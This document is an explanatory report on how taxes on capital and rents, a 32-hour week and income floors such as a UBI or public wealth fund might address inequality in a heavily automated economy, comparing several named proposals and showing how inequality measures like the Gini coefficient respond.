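# Taxes, Shorter Working Hours and an Income Floor for a Heavily Automated Economy, and How to Assess Their Effects on Inequality

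## What a heavily automated economy would change about wages, capital and taxes

In a heavily automated economy, machines and software do most of the paid work, so most income goes to the people who own them. No country has such an economy yet. Economists have begun to plan for one because most households live on wages, and governments raise much of their money by taxing those wages. If human work loses most of its market value, households will lose income and governments will lose tax revenue. Proposed remedies include very high tax rates on top incomes, taxes on land and capital, a shorter working week, and an income floor, below which nobody's income can fall.

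### How income divides between labour and capital

Everything an economy produces in a year ends up as somebody's income. The labour share is the part that goes to people for working, as wages, salaries and benefits such as employer health insurance. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of assets as profit, interest and rent. If a café has 1,000 dollars left each day after paying its suppliers and pays 600 of that to its staff, its labour share is 60 per cent.

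The labour share in US businesses outside farming was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It had stayed roughly between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). A broader Commerce Department measure, which compares employees' pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, was 49.6 per cent in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. The rest of that income includes sales taxes, the earnings of the self-employed and the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines, as well as what shareholders and landlords receive.

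The split of income between labour and capital matters for inequality because capital is spread much less evenly than labour. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out that each person has only one brain and must be present to use it, so skills and pay differ only within limits. People can accumulate capital indefinitely and leave it to their children. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini coefficients (0 means everyone has the same, 1 means one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Ownership of technology start-ups is more unequal still. They expect AI to be at the most unequal end of this range, because training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of firms can do it, and a firm with the best software can copy it onto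 as much hardware as it can get.

A small example shows what happens when income moves from labour to capital. Suppose ten people have a total income of 100. Wages make up 60, split equally, so everyone earns 6. Capital income makes up the other 40. One person owns 70 per cent of the capital and receives 28, while the other nine share 12. The large owner's total income is 34 and each of the others has 7.33. If machines take over enough work that wages fall to 20 and capital income rises to 80, and nobody buys or sells any assets, the large owner has 58 and each of the others 4.67. Total output would then have to grow by 57 per cent to bring the nine back to where they started, and by that point the large owner would have about 91.

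Growiec and colleagues give the general rule as a formula. Leaving out taxes and counting AI as a kind of capital, and measuring wages and capital income each relative to its own average, it reduces to this:

variance of income = (capital share)² × variance of capital income + (labour share)² × variance of wages + 2 × (capital share) × (labour share) × covariance of the two

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the ten-person economy everyone earns the same wage, so only capital income contributes to the variance, and doubling the capital share from 40 to 80 per cent quadruples it. In real economies the covariance between wages and capital income is positive, because people with large holdings also tend to have high salaries.

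### Three scenarios for wages

How far the labour share falls depends on what AI can do without people. Growiec and colleagues study this with a deliberately simple model. Production needs physical capital, which includes computer chips, robots, buildings and equipment, and instructions for running that capital, which can come from people or AI. Extra machines cannot make up for missing instructions, or the reverse, so whichever is scarce limits output and earns a large part of the income.

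If AI remains a tool that is useful only when a person directs it, as design software is for an architect, it becomes steadily cheaper and more plentiful while the number of people able to direct it hardly changes. Human work therefore stays scarce, and the labour share settles at a stable level. The share of income going to owners of AI rises at first, and inequality rises with it, but that share then falls towards zero as AI becomes abundant.

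Under partial automation, machines do some essential tasks without people, while others still need them. If a law firm's software drafts contracts for almost nothing but clients insist on a human negotiator, the firm can take on only as many contracts as its negotiators can handle, so negotiators become expensive. Economists call the general effect Baumol's cost disease, in which some activities become very cheap and spending gradually shifts towards those that do not. In the long run, the labour share in the model reaches the same level as when AI is only a tool, but output rises more and inequality may stay high for longer before it does.

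This reassuring result assumes that every displaced worker moves into the tasks that remain, but a contract drafter may not make a good negotiator. Growiec and colleagues expect large pay gaps between workers. People whose jobs consist of essential tasks that resist automation would probably see big pay rises, whereas people whose whole job a machine can do would earn no more than the machine costs to run. There can therefore be a good deal of hardship even when the labour share is high.

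Under full automation, machines can do every essential task more cheaply than people, so human work is no longer the bottleneck in any of them. Physical capital, above all compute and robots, becomes the scarce input instead. In the model, capital's share of income tends to one and labour's to zero. Income from AI software may rise sharply before hardware becomes the constraint, and because so few people own the software, inequality could temporarily exceed its eventual level. Automation may affect manual workers later than office workers if robots lag behind software.

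Wages could stay well above zero even if labour's share of income fell close to zero, because one per cent of the income of an economy a hundred times larger than today's would equal all of today's income. But under full automation, nobody will pay a person much more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, and that cost keeps falling as the technology improves. The exception would be work that customers specifically want a person to do.

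Growiec and colleagues describe only the direction of these changes. They leave market structure and people's preferences unspecified, and they give no dates or magnitudes for the scenarios. They also assume that people, rather than autonomous AI systems, continue to own the capital. If AI systems owned it, a government would have little to redistribute.

### What governments tax now

According to Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), advanced economies rely mainly on taxing labour income, supplemented by taxes on consumption. In the United States, payroll taxes, which apply only to wages, raised about 35 per cent of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The individual income tax raised about 49 per cent, and the tax on company profits about 11 per cent. Wages make up most of the income on which Americans pay individual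 income tax. If two-thirds of that tax's receipts come from wages, then wages supply roughly two-thirds of all federal revenue.

A tax base is the quantity a government taxes, such as wages for a payroll tax or the value of a site for a land tax. When the base shrinks, revenue falls even if the rate stays the same. Taxes on growing capital income replace only part of the revenue lost from wages, because governments generally tax labour at higher rates than capital and collect the money more reliably, as Cheng and Schaal (2026) point out in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*. Suppose the tax rate is 30 per cent on labour income and 15 per cent on capital income. If labour income is 60 and capital income is 40, the government collects 18 plus 6, or 24. If they are 20 and 80, it collects 6 plus 12, or 18. Output would then have to grow by a third to restore the old revenue, at a time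 when many more people would need support. Raising the tax rate on wages would not solve the problem. Korinek and Lockwood prove that the most a government can collect from wages, as a share of output, tends to zero as the capital share approaches one.

Public debate often confuses marginal and average tax rates. The marginal rate is the tax on the next unit of income, and the average rate is total tax divided by total income. If income is taxed at 20 per cent up to 50,000 dollars and 60 per cent above that, someone with an income of 60,000 dollars pays 10,000 on the first 50,000 and 6,000 on the rest. Their marginal rate is 60 per cent, but their average rate is just under 27 per cent. A 60 per cent top rate therefore takes much less than 60 per cent of total income from most of the people it applies to.

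Tax incidence means who ends up worse off because of a tax, regardless of who sends the money to the government. Suppose employers must pay a new tax of 10 dollars per worker per day, and the daily wage was 100 dollars. If they cut the wage to 92 dollars, workers bear 8 dollars of the tax and employers bear 2. The side that finds it harder to go elsewhere usually bears more of a tax. Workers may therefore bear part of a tax on capital, because capital can move abroad more easily than they can.

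The most useful distinction for taxing capital is between a normal return and an economic rent. The normal return is what an investor must expect to earn, allowing for risk, before making an investment. Economic rent is any return above that. Suppose investors will put 100 million dollars into a data centre only if they expect it to earn at least 8 million a year, and they expect it to earn 20 million. The normal return is 8 million and the rent is 12 million. A 50 per cent tax on the rent alone would leave the investors 14 million, so they would still build. A 70 per cent tax on the whole 20 million would leave them 6 million, which is less than the normal return, so they would not build.

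Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing rents heavily and, in today's economy, leaving the normal return untaxed. They concede that the two are hard to tell apart. If nine in ten ventures fail, the large profit on the tenth may only be the return investors needed to back all ten. Some economists also disagree with the recommendation. Korinek and Lockwood note that a 2011 paper by Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommended taxing capital income without exempting the normal return.

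### What the data show so far

The labour share started falling well before current AI systems existed. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose and hours worked stayed flat. Automation would produce this pattern, but it covers only one quarter. Over the full year productivity grew 2.4 per cent, close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

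Evidence on jobs points to a narrow effect among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track American employment using records from the payroll company ADP. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents their August 2026 update, which finds no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment is about 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of similarly aged workers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, pay has changed little, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

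Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report a similar pattern in France in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France. They find that permanent hires of young people have dropped more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

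Other researchers have found no clear effect of AI on employment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's household survey and finds no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates and young people without degrees. The result holds even when the count includes people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed. Yale's Budget Lab also saw no clear link between AI and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

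These results conflict less than they seem to. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues compares employment across occupations, while Fairlie and Wu compare unemployment across groups of people. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a shop job therefore adds to the gap in the payroll study but doesn't change the unemployment rate. Either way, workers aged 22 to 25 earn too little of total wages for their difficulties to explain much of the fall in the labour share.

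A heavily automated economy therefore remains hypothetical, and economists disagree about how likely it is. Cheng and Schaal describe one camp that sees AI as a normal technology that will move workers between jobs, as earlier machines did, and another that expects it to push people out of work altogether. They think both may be right, one after the other. Korinek and Lockwood consider large-scale displacement plausible enough to plan for but not certain, since demand for some things made by people may persist even if machines become very capable. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech covered by Reuters that much depends on whether competition turns AI into "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" or a few companies and their investors keep the gains.

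Current data cannot show which of these views is right. In Growiec and colleagues' model, partial and full automation look similar at first, with AI's share of income and inequality both rising. They diverge only later, when it becomes clear whether any essential task still needs a person.

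## The packages that have been proposed

Economists, politicians and AI companies have proposed remedies before knowing which kind of automation is coming. Most of their packages would raise money from owners of capital and distribute it, and some would also shorten the working week. No government has adopted any of them. The two oldest specify tax rates, while the AI companies' proposals, which are among the newest, name taxes but give no rates.

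### Taxing wealth and sharing it out

Thomas Piketty, a French economist who studies the history of inequality, set out the fullest programme in his 2019 book *Capital and Ideology*. He wrote it in response to rising inequality in general, and his argument does not involve AI. His income tax rises from 10 per cent for someone on half the average income to 40 per cent at twice the average, 60 per cent at ten times and 90 per cent at ten thousand times. These are average rates, so someone at the top rate would keep a tenth of their income. He adds a yearly wealth tax of 1 per cent at twice average wealth, 5 per cent at ten times and 90 per cent at ten thousand times. Fortunes of that size would disappear within a few years, as he intends.

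Piketty proposes taxes on wealth and inheritance that would raise about 5 per cent of national income and pay for a grant to everyone at the age of 25, worth about 120,000 euros in rich countries. An income tax would raise about 45 per cent of national income. Most of that would fund public services and pensions, and about 5 per cent of national income would fund a basic income. The basic income would go to the roughly 30 per cent of people with the lowest incomes and shrink as their other income rose, so it is not a universal basic income (UBI), which pays every person the same amount without conditions. Most of the plan's revenue would come from the income tax, which in a heavily automated economy would have to be raised mostly from capital income.

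In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of work towards zero and proposed taxing capital. Companies above a certain size would hand over 2.5 per cent of their market value every year in their own shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value in cash. A fund would divide the shares and cash equally among all American adults. Altman discussed the idea with the tax economist William Gale in a 2022 webinar run by the research institute GovAI, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*.

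Altman valued American companies at 50 trillion dollars and private land at 30 trillion, assumed both values would double in ten years, and took off 15 per cent because the tax would lower their prices. That leaves 136 trillion dollars. A 2.5 per cent tax on it would raise 3.4 trillion a year, or about 13,500 dollars for each of 250 million adults. The official poverty guideline for an American living alone was 12,880 dollars in 2021, so the payment would be a modest income floor, and inflation would have made it worth less by 2031. Without the assumed doubling, the same calculation gives 6,800 dollars.

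Altman suggested that Congress pass the law early but let it take effect only after the economy had grown by 50 per cent, so that nobody would have to give up anything they already had. His plan also relied on falling prices, because handing out money would achieve little if housing and health care kept getting more expensive. If robots built houses from cheap materials, the money in the fund would buy more.

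### Sanders on hours, robots and shares

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has built up a package over several years. His Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, introduced in March 2024, would lower the overtime threshold from 40 to 32 hours a week over four years and forbid employers to cut weekly pay in return. Someone who earns 1,000 dollars for 40 hours costs 25 dollars an hour. At 32 hours and the same pay, the cost is 31.25 dollars, so an employer breaks even only if the worker produces 25 per cent more per hour. His office's fact sheet, *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, cites an estimate that 28 per cent of American workers could have a four-day week within a decade thanks to AI.

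*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), published in October by Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, combines the shorter week with several other proposals. It calls for a robot tax on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers whom AI has harmed, but does not specify the rate of the tax or what it would apply to. Large corporations would also have to give workers at least 20 per cent of their stock and let them elect at least 45 per cent of the board. The report's headline forecast, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, is weak evidence for these proposals because the staff got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks in federal job descriptions a machine could do, a limitation they acknowledge.

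The most specific part came in June 2026 with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to every company with more than 200 million dollars a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the public owned half the company. A firm with 100 shares would issue another 100, which would leave its existing owners with half the company, and it would pay no cash. Firms with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations first. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares.

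Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent yearly payout from the fund would give everyone in the country more than 1,000 dollars. That payout would total 350 billion dollars, enough to match the estimate, but under the bill no payout may require the fund to sell its shares. The money would therefore have to come mainly from dividends. Large American companies typically pay out between 1 and 2 per cent of their market value a year, which would bring the fund roughly 200 to 400 dollars a person. Share prices might also fall if investors expected the commission to put other goals ahead of profit.

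### What the AI companies propose

OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with a 13-page paper from its global affairs team. *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the paper suggests relying more on taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate income and sustained returns from AI, and exploring taxes on automated labour. The paper also proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* notes that the company gave no tax rates or method of collection.

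OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is less specific about taxes than Altman's essay of five years earlier, which gave a rate, a base and a payment per person. The paper presents its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and OpenAI has since funded 14 outside projects to develop such ideas. According to the headline of an article in Fortune (2026), critics called the paper's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

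In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes first slowing job losses with tax breaks for employers who keep their staff and with wage insurance, which makes up some of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a worse job. If AI permanently reduces demand for labour, he expects long-term income support to become necessary, perhaps through a universal basic income. He suggests funding it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, but gives no rates.

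The details are in a framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, which ties each measure to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5 per cent, the government would set up investment accounts for all Americans, which could hold shares in AI companies, and introduce wage insurance and retraining grants.
- At about 10 per cent, it would lengthen unemployment insurance automatically and make monthly payments to people who had used up their benefits.
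- Above historical peaks, benefits would move towards one common level for everyone, because paying people in proportion to a wage they lost years ago becomes hard to justify.

Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the last stage. It lists possible sources of new revenue, including taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, and possible ways to spend it, including a UBI and a sovereign wealth fund.

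### A tax that pays for jobs

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would spend the tax revenue on work. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), is dated 6 August 2026 and is now with two committees. It would tax large AI companies on either the tokens they process (the small chunks of text that AI models read and write) or their sales of AI services, whichever tax is larger. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, the rates start at 2 per cent of the value of tokens and 3 per cent of sales. They rise once unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, passes 5 per cent.

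All the revenue would go to a new federal agency that would make grants for jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Representative Greg Casar's office, includes an argument for this design from the computer scientist Serena Booth. She argues that the tax will raise little unless AI replaces many workers, in which case the money will be there. That is sensible, but the amounts are small at first. If AI companies sold a trillion dollars of services a year, a 3 per cent tax would raise 30 billion dollars. At 75,000 dollars a job including benefits, that would pay for 400,000 jobs, whereas 10 per cent unemployment in the United States means about 17 million people out of work. The bill would therefore depend on its rates rising steeply.

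*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for how the coming years of AI could go well, combines permits with a citizen's dividend, an equal payment to every citizen. A tax sets the price of an activity and lets firms decide how much of it to do, while a permit system sets the amount and lets firms' demand determine the price. If a government sells the permits, the proceeds can fund a dividend just as tax revenue can, and they grow with demand without anyone having to choose a new rate.

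### How the packages compare

| Package | Where the money comes from | What people receive | Working week | Rates | Costing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piketty, 2019 | Income, wealth and inheritance taxes | Basic income for those with least, grant at 25 | No change | Full schedule | As shares of national income |
| Altman, 2021 | Large companies' shares and private land | Equal yearly payment to adults in cash and shares | No change | 2.5% a year on each | About $13,500 per adult after ten years |
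| Sanders, 2024–2026 | Half of AI companies' shares, robot tax | Payments from a public fund, stock for workers | 32 hours at full pay | 50% of shares, none for robot tax | Fund and first payment only |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Capital gains, corporate income, AI returns | Stake in a public wealth fund | Trials of 32 hours at full pay | None | None |
| Amodei and Anthropic, 2026 | Taxes on AI companies or capital gains | Wage insurance, longer benefits, investment accounts, possibly UBI | No change | None | None |
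| Casar, 2026 | Tokens or sales of AI services | Public-interest jobs | No change | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | No revenue estimate in the announcement |

Of the people proposing these packages, Altman and Amodei would pay the most. Both run companies that would owe taxes on AI, and wealthy investors and founders would bear much of any increase in capital gains tax. Their support carries some weight because people rarely lobby for taxes on themselves, but it commits them to little while the rate is unspecified. Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but doesn't say how much that is. The only firm figure it gives is 350 million dollars for policy research and a fellowship programme, in a summary, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei has also appealed to billionaires' self-interest. In an earlier essay that Fortune covered in January 2026,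 he told them that if they did not back a good version of the tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI has discussed with the White House giving the government 1 to 5 per cent of its shares to start a public fund. For every trillion dollars of a company's value, a 5 per cent stake is worth about 150 dollars per American. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each person about 7 dollars. Other companies would have to give shares too, or the government would have to take a much larger stake, before such a fund could support anyone.

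### Why combine several measures

In the 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy tools as it has goals. A heavily automated economy creates several goals, since households need an income, the government needs revenue and people may want a share of the remaining work. A 32-hour week does not help someone whose entire job can be done more cheaply by a machine. A steep tax on the rich narrows the gap between them and everyone else, but people without wages still have nothing to live on unless the government distributes the revenue. A UBI without a new tax requires the government to borrow or cut other spending.

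Timing is another reason to combine policies. Anthropic wants to open investment accounts before unemployment rises because they grow slowly, and says they must be paired with income support. At 7 per cent a year, 1,000 dollars grows to about 2,000 in ten years, which is little help to someone who loses a job in the second year. Unemployment insurance can pay within weeks but gives nobody a lasting stake in the economy. Combining the two also protects people if predictions of how far automation will go are wrong.

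But the parts of a package can also work against each other. Full pay for 32 hours makes each hour of human work 25 per cent more expensive unless productivity rises, which gives employers another reason to buy machines. A tax on automation would partly offset that incentive, but it would also slow the growth meant to fund everything else. Anthropic warns that some of its early measures could do harm later by tying income more closely to employment when society needs to loosen that link. Politicians also disagree about the goal. Common Dreams quotes Casar calling a small UBI that makes high unemployment more tolerable "a bad idea", because he wants to keep people in work.

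### Does the existing welfare state already suffice?

Matt Bruenig, the founder of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank, objects that the welfare state can already do what these packages are meant to do. He argues that modern economies already support many people who do not work. Fewer than half of Americans have a job, and the rest include children, pensioners, students, carers, and disabled and unemployed people. They live on pensions, benefits and what their families share with them. If AI puts more people out of work, they will join groups for which governments already have programmes, so the task is to make those programmes generous and pay for them. Countries can start doing that today without predicting what AI will do.

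A government that already pays pensions and child benefits can raise them much faster than it can set up a new fund, which is a strong argument for using them to deliver support. The more ambitious packages tend to treat living without wages as a new condition, which is a weakness because many pensioners and children already live that way.

Bruenig's objection is less convincing when applied to the United States today, and on the question of funding. Unemployment insurance assumes that people will soon find another job, and it ends after a fixed period. Anthropic points out that claims overwhelmed many state systems during the pandemic, and that those systems took months to carry out emergency extensions. Bigger programmes would not pay for themselves either, and the government would still lose revenue from wages however well it spent the money. The objection is therefore a stronger argument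 against a new income floor than against a new tax base. Bruenig has proposed a national fund that would own shares on behalf of all Americans and pay them a dividend.

### Does redistribution leave ownership untouched?

Others object that taxes and payments do not go far enough. A tax takes part of what owners receive each year, but they still own the machines, decide how to use them and have money to spend on politics. A later government can repeal the tax, and people who live on the payments would then have no wages to fall back on and could not threaten to strike. Sanders makes this argument about control, and wants the public to be able to slow AI down as well as profit from it. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that government stakes in companies have civic benefits that critics overlook.

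The objection applies more strongly to some packages than to others. Casar's bill and a higher capital gains tax would leave ownership unchanged. Piketty would break up the largest fortunes and give every young adult some capital and employees half the votes on company boards. Altman's tax would also transfer ownership, but slowly. If companies gave up 2.5 per cent of their shares every year, the original owners' holding would take about 27 years to fall by half, whereas Sanders's bill would halve it at once.

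Shares and taxes can be close substitutes as sources of public revenue. If a company makes a profit of 100 and pays all of it out, owning half the shares and taxing profits at 50 per cent both bring the public 50. Shares also carry voting rights and a claim on profits that the company keeps and reinvests. Sanders's commission could use these votes to put worker welfare or public safety ahead of a company's financial interests, but whenever this reduced profits, the public's dividend would shrink too.

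Public ownership does not take the payments out of politics either. Alaska has owned a fund built on oil revenue for 50 years. Sanders's bill cites it as a model and lists the yearly cheque each resident received: 3,284 dollars in 2022, 1,312 in 2023, 1,702 in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025. State politicians set the payment in each year's budget, and it fell because they chose to spend more of the money on other things, not because the fund lost two-thirds of its value.

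## What it means for a policy to reduce inequality, and how that is measured

Supporters of most of these packages expect them to reduce inequality, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Piketty's grant at age 25 would spread wealth, which is what people own at a given moment. Altman's yearly payment would spread income, which is what they receive over a period. Sanders's 32-hour week would spread free time. A package can narrow one of these gaps while leaving another unchanged or widening it.

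### Inequality of what, among whom and over how long

Free time is the easiest to overlook. If a worker's week falls from 40 hours to 32 at full pay, every income statistic stays the same, although the worker has gained eight hours. Economists can count free time as income if they put a price on it. *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* (Clarke and Kopczuk, 2025) uses the US minimum wage as an illustrative price. But under full automation an hour of human work might sell for almost nothing, so free time priced from wages would count for almost nothing just when people had more of it than ever.

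Consumption, meaning what people spend, is usually more equal than income because people with high incomes save a larger share of what they earn. A tax on profits that rich owners would have reinvested could therefore narrow the income gap considerably but barely change the consumption gap.

Measured inequality also depends on whether income is counted before or after taxes and transfers. Suppose one government taxes income from capital and distributes the proceeds equally as cash, while another gives everyone shares that pay the same amount in dividends. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, households end up with the same incomes under both policies. But dividends count as pretax income, whereas the cash payments appear only after taxes and transfers, so pretax figures would show inequality falling only under the share policy.

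Most inequality statistics cover a single year. Clarke and Kopczuk point out that a student's low income at 20 is not necessarily unfair, and that someone who inherits a house looks rich for only one year. Jeff Larrimore and David Splinter find in *Income Mobility of the Top One Percent* (2025) that a third of Americans in the top 1 per cent have left it after a year and two-thirds after a decade. Allowing for movement over two decades lowers the top 1 per cent's share of income by more than a tenth. Some of that movement comes from people's careers, so one-year figures might overstate lifetime inequality less in an economy where hardly anyone could work their way up.

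National borders can change how much inequality is measured. In the ten-person economy described earlier, automation left one large owner with 58 and nine people with 4.67 each, which is a Gini coefficient of 0.48. If the owner moves abroad and takes the income along, the country's Gini falls to zero, although the nine who remain still have 4.67 each. A country that imports its AI could look equal because the owners live elsewhere. A country that taxed its AI companies and paid the money to its citizens would become more equal, but the gap between its citizens and the rest of the world might grow.

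### Gini coefficients, top shares and variance

The Gini coefficient compares the typical gap between two people with the average income:

Gini = average gap between two people ÷ (2 × average income)

The average gap covers every possible pair, including each person paired with themselves. Take three people with incomes of 20, 50 and 130. The gaps are 30, 80 and 110, and each occurs twice among the nine pairs, so the average gap is 440 ÷ 9, or 48.9. Dividing this by 133.3, which is twice the average income of 66.7, gives a Gini of 0.367.

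A top share is the fraction of all income that goes to the richest group. In this example, the richest person receives 65 per cent. The variance is 2,156, but it grows fourfold if every income doubles, so economists often divide it by the square of the average income, which gives 0.485. This scaled variance, like the Gini and the top share, does not change when all incomes grow by the same percentage.

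The measures differ in how they respond to a transfer. If the middle person gives 10 to the poorest, the incomes change from 20, 50 and 130 to 30, 40 and 130. The Gini falls by 9 per cent and the variance by 6 per cent, but the top share is still 65 per cent. If the 10 comes from the richest person instead, the Gini falls by 18 per cent and the variance by 31 per cent. The variance falls by more because it squares each income's distance from the average, which gives extreme incomes more weight. Top shares suit questions about the very rich and are easy to explain, but they cannot show whether an income floor has helped the poor at the expense of the middle.

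Suppose that everyone receives 30 from outside the economy, for example from a foreign donor. Alternatively, suppose that the government taxes all income at 30 per cent, which raises 60, and pays 20 to each person.

| | Incomes | Gini | Richest person's share | Variance | Scaled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20, 50, 130 | 0.367 | 65% | 2,156 | 0.485 |
| 30 each from outside | 50, 80, 160 | 0.253 | 55% | 2,156 | 0.231 |
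| 30% tax, paid back equally | 34, 55, 111 | 0.257 | 56% | 1,056 | 0.238 |

The tax lowers the Gini by exactly 30 per cent, and this is a general rule. Call the tax rate t and the average income m. Someone with income y pays ty and receives tm, which leaves (1 − t)y + tm. Everyone receives the same tm, so it cancels out of the gap between any two people, and every gap shrinks to (1 − t) times its old size. The average income is still m because the government pays out all it collects. The Gini therefore falls by the tax rate, whatever the incomes were to begin with. If each person receives some other amount b, the formula becomes:

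new Gini = old Gini × (1 − t)m ÷ ((1 − t)m + b)

With no payment (b = 0), the Gini does not change. A flat tax reduces inequality only through how the government uses the revenue. The rule assumes that nobody earns less, hides income or moves away because of the tax.

An equal payment leaves the absolute variance of incomes unchanged, as the table shows, and Growiec and colleagues conclude from this that a UBI on its own is neutral for inequality. But they define their own measure on incomes divided by the average, and by that measure a payment from outside more than halves inequality in this example. The Gini falls by almost a third, although they write that it would be "slightly affected". How much it falls depends on how large the payment is compared with average income.

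A tax on capital income alone can reduce inequality more per dollar raised than a tax on all income. In the ten-person economy before automation, wages were equal and capital income was 40 out of 100. A 30 per cent tax on capital income would raise 12, and paying it out equally would cut the Gini by 30 per cent, from 0.24 to 0.168. Raising the same 12 from all income would take a 12 per cent tax and cut the Gini by only 12 per cent. This advantage shrinks as capital's share of income approaches one, because the two taxes then fall on nearly the same income.

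### The income that tax returns miss

To use these formulas, researchers need to know everyone's income, which economists disagree about even for the United States. National income is everything a country's residents earn from production in a year. Only 58 per cent of US national income appeared on individual tax returns in 2019. The rest includes untaxed business profits, profits that companies keep and employer health insurance, and researchers have to decide who received it.

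The best-known dispute is over how much the share of income going to the richest 1 per cent of Americans has grown. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, find that it rose by 4.4 percentage points before tax between 1979 and 2019, and by 1.4 points after taxes and transfers. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in a comment with the same title, put the rises at about 8.2 and 6.6 points. For 2019 they find a pretax share of 19.0 per cent, against Auten and Splinter's 13.8.

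Both sides agree that the income people report to the tax authorities has become far more concentrated. They disagree about the rest, and Piketty and colleagues trace most of the difference to a few items:

| Item | Size, % of national income in 2019 | Part assigned to top 1% by Piketty and colleagues | Part assigned to top 1% by Auten and Splinter | Gap in top 1% share, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
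| Partnerships' untaxed profits | 2.2 | 65% | 11% | 1.2 |
| S-corporations' untaxed profits | 1.7 | 56% | 28% | 0.5 |
| Other companies' retained profits | 3.1 | 33% | 28% | 0.2 |
| Unreported income | 4.6 | 28% | 11% | 0.8 |
| Sales taxes and tariffs | 6.6 | 19% | 7% | 0.8 |
| Public services (after-tax income only) | 15.7 | 15% | 6% | 1.4 |

The largest pretax item arises because American tax law lets businesses deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out. A partnership that earns 10 million dollars and spends it all on machines may report no taxable profit, although its owners now have the machines. Piketty and colleagues assign this hidden profit to people who report partnership income or losses. Auten and Splinter assign it according to the deductions on individual returns. Only 5 per cent of those deductions come from partnerships, and most come from the self-employed, who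 are much less rich.

Auten and Splinter replied in 2025 to an earlier version of this criticism, saying that their method better fits the actual distribution of partnership depreciation. Piketty and colleagues have the stronger case on this item, because the top 1 per cent received between 55 and 72 per cent under each of the several assumptions they tried about who owns the partnerships. The item also matters for a heavily automated economy, in which businesses would buy a lot of equipment.

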